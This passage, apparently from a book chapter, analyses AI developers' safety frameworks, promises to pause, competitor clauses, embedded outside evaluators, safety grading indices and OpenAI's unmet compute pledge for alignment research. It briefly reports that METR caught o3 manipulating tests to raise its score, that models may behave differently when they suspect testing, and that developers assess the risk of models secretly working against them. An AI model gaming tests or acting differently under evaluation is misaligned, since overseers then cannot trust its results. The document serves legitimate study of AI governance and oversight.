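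Alpha starts with automated tests, such as questions about obtaining and growing a dangerous organism. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide the model's knowledge. If the score passes a level Alpha set in advance, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group can ask for slower studies before deciding, such as laboratory trials by outside experts.

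If the model has crossed the threshold, Alpha lists the ways someone could use it to cause mass harm and shows how its safeguards would prevent each one. It might train the model to refuse, monitor conversations, or give access only to people it has vetted. The advisory group then recommends for or against release. The company's leadership decides and can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

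If the safeguards are inadequate, Alpha can't release the model but can keep training it if its security is good enough. At the higher "Critical" level, development must stop too, and the 2025 framework doesn't specify any safeguards that would let it resume. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI was still rewriting its framework in August 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already close to the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The new monitoring alone had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and it released the model within days. A developer that writes a safety standard while a valuable model is awaiting release has a reason to write one that the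 model can meet.

A model can also cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic (2023) planned for this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by testing a model each time its effective computing power, which also counts improvements in method, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If that level is 24 units, the warning starts at 4. A test at 3.9 units would not trigger the warning, but the next test, at 15.6, would do so while the model is still below 24. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it could not estimate with confidence how far a model was from the dangerous level.

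### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. If the test had triggered too early, the company would write a better one and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which matters for a start-up that depends on growth.

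Anthropic's policy stated in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did not justify Anthropic's own models being dangerous, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing toward a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

The policy's second version widened that exception, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would press the US government to act. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate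 safeguards. Many readers thought the promise was firmer than it was, and Williams and Freund criticized Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What Anthropic will do alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. This is Beta's position in the bottom-left cell of the two-developer table, where Alpha is fast and Beta is careful. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

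Anthropic's policy now has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to meet both lists for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The lists differ most for automated research, where AI speeds up the development of AI itself.

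Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to reach that threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if computing power and better methods each used to contribute a factor of 3 a year, or 9 together, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for a factor of 81 a year.

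At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that neither could its own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical development work, examine its models' behavior, improve its search for weaknesses in their safeguards, and publish reports for outside review. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

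Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the danger was low, but these results did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. The US federal government had also turned against regulation. Finally, a single company could not achieve some of the security that later levels might need. The research institute RAND considered its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

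The thresholds have also moved as models came closer to them. An older threshold was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and crossing it required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but that ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. In July, Anthropic specified that a large boost from AI would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing. Its explanation is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and it published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway. Still, a developer that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it can avoid the safeguards attached to that threshold.

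Anthropic eventually declared the new threshold met. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, according to its November 10 filing to investors, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had just concluded that even Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed it, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

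Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards. Version 3.4 contains no such general rule, though since April the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The decision is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a binding promise, but the company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

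### Goals and reports in place of the pause

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause mainly with public disclosure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates, but the company says these goals are "not hard commitments". It may change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of a specific goal with a measurable result, although Anthropic measured the result itself. In February 2026, the company set out to build a method that would match all the participants in its bug bounty program at finding jailbreaks. The program pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic had moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. It declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September.

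Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that are significantly more dangerous. Each report must explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. The August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that a model might work against its developers, and splits the case for safety into eight claims that a reader can dispute one by one.

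The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve these reports. The board and Anthropic's trust must also approve a report if Anthropic believes that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk and its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals creating much of that risk anyway. Such a report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to bring about regulation. Anthropic may still cite competition as a reason for taking risks, but it must do so openly.

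Anthropic must get an outside review only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have any financial interest in Anthropic and who see a nearly complete version of the report. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but it doesn't have to wait for the comments before deciding.

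### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its rivals. The first is a clear lead, meaning that Anthropic has developed a model past the automated-research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

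This is the firmest of the three promises, and it applies when a developer has the least to lose by waiting. It probably didn't apply in November 2026. Mills had reported that OpenAI also held models far stronger than those it sold, so Anthropic could hardly be sure that no rival was close.

In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protection, and delay its own work until it does. This duty doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument.

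The third promise applies when a competitor has introduced a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to catch up, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

Together, the first two promises resemble joint pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the leader waits for the follower to catch up. But joint pacing depends on seeing what the rival does, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

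When evidence about rivals is unclear, Anthropic's new policy also requires weaker safeguards than the old one did. As Williams and Freund pointed out, the old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if rivals did not keep up. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic must strengthen only if rivals strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

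### OpenAI's clause and its relatives

OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another developer builds or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It promises to share information supporting the claim that its safeguards are stronger.

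| Policy | What a rival must do | What the developer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Race recklessly toward imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its rules, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, under the conditions above |
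| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing | Keep to its own list, unless it leads clearly or all relevant rivals are safe |

Google DeepMind stated more broadly in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta defined its thresholds by comparison with other available tools. It promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so the promise does not cover dangers that those tools already create.

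OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, but they still allow risk to build up through a series of small relaxations. If a rival's downloadable model already helps novices make weapons, OpenAI adds only slightly to the existing danger by relaxing its safeguards a little. A third developer can then measure its own added risk against this slightly higher level, and a fourth against a level that is higher still. Each step may pass the test of not meaningfully increasing the risk, even though the steps together do. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it can't abandon them entirely, but it can still weaken them a lot if the rival is very careless.

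OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it makes ordinary judgments about whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's special conditions don't apply to these judgments, so competition could weaken a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

### Whether a conditional promise helps

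Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The basic objection to such clauses is that developers adopt safety frameworks to resist competitive pressure, so an exception for competition removes the commitment when it is needed most. In the two-developer table, Alpha would go fast against a fast rival if it had no framework, so a framework that lets it go fast in that case doesn't change its choice.

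The objection is correct for that case but doesn't account for the effect on a rival that hasn't decided yet. If Alpha promises to be careful for as long as Beta is, and can respond at once, Beta can no longer get 4 by going fast, because Alpha would speed up too and both would get 1. Beta does better by staying careful and getting 3. For this to work, Alpha has to notice quickly if Beta speeds up, and Beta has to believe that Alpha will stay careful if Beta does. Frameworks that depend on "strong evidence" about secretive rivals don't yet meet the first requirement.

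Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act. A report that admits to a high risk while defending the release will cause much less alarm.

Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had left the promise in place and used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. The old rules also gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they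 noted that Anthropic had kept all of its existing safeguards.

Williams and Freund's argument supports removing a false promise better than it supports the modest list that replaced it. They themselves suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither measure would have reduced its lead much. They also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation, and they worried that Anthropic was still "grading its own homework".

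### How far good practice has spread

The case for voluntary frameworks depends partly on companies copying each other's practices. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is the recollection of an executive with a stake in the theory, and he gives no figures.

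The spread of frameworks is better evidence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with frameworks by early 2026. Some of the copying is explicit. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and it credits Meta with some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic says some companies also introduced filters similar to its own against bioweapons requests.

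Competition for staff and customers is only one possible reason companies publish safety frameworks. The idea came from METR, as OpenAI acknowledges in a framework it wrote to meet legal requirements, and Anthropic thanked METR's predecessor for its help in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since required some form of framework by law. A company that published one in 2025 may have been following Anthropic, keeping a promise to governments or preparing for regulation.

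The parts of safety frameworks that spread most easily, such as published thresholds and reports, don't require a developer to give up a lead. An unconditional promise to stop would be far more damaging to its competitive position if the developer ever had to keep it, and Anthropic itself withdrew its version. Exceptions for competition also spread. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published theirs within six months. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises without copying the new reports.

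OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for itself. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document its safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's 2025 framework had focused mainly on release, except for the most dangerous models. Fear is a more likely explanation for the change than imitation of Anthropic. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published six weeks earlier, had pointed to the Hugging Face breach and to the first signs that Astra might be a Critical model.

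## Independent checks on whether promises were kept

Outsiders have tried to check whether developers did what they promised in their safety frameworks. Until 2026, these outsiders mostly had to rely on documents the companies chose to publish. A few evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, under terms negotiated with each company.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which set up no system for checking whether they were kept. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding unreleased weights against theft and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

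*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect threats from its own staff. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

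| Company | Questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

All 16 companies described what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information. On protecting weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent, but that is impossible with 11 zeros and no company above two thirds.)

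A zero means only that the researchers found no published proof. A company may guard its weights well without publishing how, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models. A "yes" can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies scored full marks for watermarking sound and images because they made no models that produce either.

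### The Seoul commitments

The companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024 also agreed to stop developing models whose risks they could not mitigate, according to Tech Monitor. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitment.

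"Every part" is a strict standard. Meta was on the list even though it had published a framework that month, so the overall result doesn't distinguish companies with incomplete frameworks from those with none.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, developed criteria for grading what the frameworks contain. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds, which safeguards it plans and who oversees the decisions. The Future of Life Institute uses these criteria in its index, but its own reviewers assign the grades.

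### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies in six areas. Seven specialists in AI research and governance, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, assigned the grades. They considered 37 indicators and could decide how much weight to give each. The evidence, collected up to June 3, included company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered.

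| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control. The other three areas, not shown here, are current harms, governance and information sharing.

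Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The missing survey may explain part of the drop, but the institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some indicators reflect its views. A company can improve its grade by endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Answering the institute's survey can also improve the grade.

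The index's finding most relevant to competition is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some of them cited what competitors might do. This finding doesn't depend on the index's grades, and anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

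### Why the scores measure disclosure

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. If one company tested a model for three months, repaired a serious fault and published nothing, while another tested for a week and published a long report, the second would score higher on most of these questions.

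A developer under competitive pressure can therefore raise its score by publishing more, without giving up any of its lead. The scores are more reliable when the promise was to publish something, as it was in Seoul, because a developer that publishes nothing has broken it.

### Evidence of shortened testing

Outside testers have sometimes said they had little time. In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in less time than it had spent on an earlier model, o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still caught o3 manipulating tests to raise its score, and it thought more work would have revealed higher capabilities.

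OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. It said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. This is consistent with METR's account, since testers can receive several versions and still have too little time with them.

OpenAI also says it has supported independent tests of early model versions before release since GPT-4. However, METR and Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models, tested GPT-4o in 2024 after the text version was already public.

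Evaluators can also run out of suitable tests. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to show quickly what the model could not do (METR, 2026). The model did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

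These cases show that outside testing was brief or late, but they don't show why. OpenAI was competing hard in 2025, so competitive pressure is a plausible reason for the short test of o3. Stronger evidence would be an internal schedule that the company shortened after a rival announced a launch, but outside testers would rarely see one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company can also check whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

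METR tried a limited version of this in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also reported that, in a separate exercise, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

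On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Six people received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can remove confidential information.

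This is a real change from METR's earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, and they based it only on the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but readers had to trust that the company would not have blocked a harsher one.

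Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

### What METR could publish

METR's first report under the new arrangement appeared on November 5. Its staff had been at Anthropic since August 12, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models for the analysis. It can afford to work unpaid because it had about $71 million in funding commitments by August.

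METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. A doubling of that kind would meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

In August, Anthropic had publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the internal version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR's report may not have prompted Anthropic's declaration, five days later, that it had met the threshold, but METR needed inside access to show how much doubt the public statement had left out.

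METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows that competition limits how much of an evaluator's work the public can check. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, because a rival could copy a method described in a safety report. METR could at least say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence.

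### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access as well. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models secretly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the facts independently |
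| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models to monitor and correct training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI has not released |

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI reserves the right to remove confidential information and to ask for a delay before publication. It can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

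Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will also receive the unredacted report.

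Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought that the agreements fall short of the promise and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

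Even with full access, test results can be hard to interpret, because models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Both see internal records and talk to staff, but US law gives the bank supervisors the right to inspect a bank without its consent. Their agencies can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers, and METR can't do any of this at Anthropic.

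Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and that METR has too few people for the job. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

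Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, who normally keep their findings confidential. METR, for example, can tell the public what it concluded. But its influence depends on someone else, such as a customer, an insurer or a government, acting on that information.

### Whether being watched is enough

Better information alone doesn't change Alpha's choice in the original two-developer table. Events since 2023 are consistent with this. The leading companies publicly weakened their promises to pause while the Future of Life Institute was grading them. A low grade only mildly embarrasses a company if customers still buy its products and investors still fund it.

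Visibility between developers can matter more when one has promised to respond to what its rivals do, as Anthropic has. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other is keeping its promises without revealing how either trains its models. A rival may need only METR's main conclusion about Anthropic, which Anthropic let METR publish.

The current agreements are too limited to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Transluce can't publish anything about OpenAI's unreleased models, which is where a secret lead would first appear. Its pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months, so OpenAI could speed up development after they leave without either noticing.

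## Money and computing power promised for safety

Developers and their backers have also promised to pay for safety work. Outsiders seldom see how much a company spends on safety or what it counts as safety spending. This makes the promises hard to check, although a specific amount should be easier to check than a promise to be careful.

The promises take four forms, which differ mainly in who can take the money back.

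| Commitment | Who controls it | How it can shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a developer's computing power | The developer's leaders | They refuse requests or give the team less in the next budget |
| Share of a developer's research budget | The developer's leaders | They cut the budget or count other work as safety |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's manager, once companies have paid in | Companies don't pay in again |
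| Grant from a foundation or government | The foundation's board or the government | The foundation's assets lose value, or the government's priorities change |

Computing power is the hardest of these for a developer to give up. Safety researchers need many chips to study large models, and the same chips could train the next model or serve paying customers. If a rival pulls ahead, those uses become more valuable, and the developer has more reason to take chips from safety research.

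### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

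The promise applied to the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, not to what it would acquire later. This could include chips the company had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute, so the promise was to a field of research rather than to a team. It also had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the last year.

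Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of computing in the first year and that this capacity doubled every year. The last two columns show the promised amount as a share of each year's capacity.

| Year starting | Total capacity | If alignment gets 20 units a year | If it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
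| July 2025 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| July 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, OpenAI would do 1,500 units of computing. Alignment would get 80 units (5.3 percent) on the generous reading and 20 units (1.3 percent) on the other. A 20 percent share of the total would be 300 units. On the less generous reading, OpenAI could wait until the last year and deliver all 20 units with 2.5 percent of that year's capacity.

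If capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent of capacity falls to 20/*g*^*t* percent after *t* years. In Gan's race model, computing power doubles every six months, so *g* is 4, and the share under the generous reading falls to 0.3 percent by the start of the fourth year.

### Refused requests

According to the half-dozen people Kahn spoke to, the team never received close to 20 percent, however the promise was interpreted. OpenAI's leaders reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction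 of the promised computing power.

The team had only about 25 people left at the end and might have struggled to use a fifth of a large company's chips, but its size doesn't explain why OpenAI refused requests for much less.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned days later. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account is consistent with competitive pressure, but nobody has linked a particular refusal of computing power to a rival's launch.

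Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its members into the company's wider research effort (Goldman, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about making future ones safe.

Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible advantages in the reorganization but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model may be able to influence it earlier. But a separate team has its own budget, which people can compare with what the company promised for safety. Once the team's members join other groups, that comparison depends on which projects the company classifies as safety work.

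In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators then asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment, which they described as 20 percent of the company's "computing resources". OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise to give 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports. It added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. Altman repeated this in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, but did not say how much OpenAI had allocated so far.

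OpenAI was right that it had not originally promised the computing power to one team alone. But the 2023 announcement reserved it for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. The 2024 version of the promise allowed OpenAI to count computing power used for those existing efforts too.

The four years end in July 2027, so on the most literal reading, OpenAI can still keep its promise by delivering the whole amount late in that period, when it would be a small share of the company's chips. But the researchers who needed the chips in 2023 and 2024 did not get them.

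### A third of the research budget

A promise can avoid this erosion if it is set as a share of current spending, so that the amount for safety grows with the total. In May 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use.

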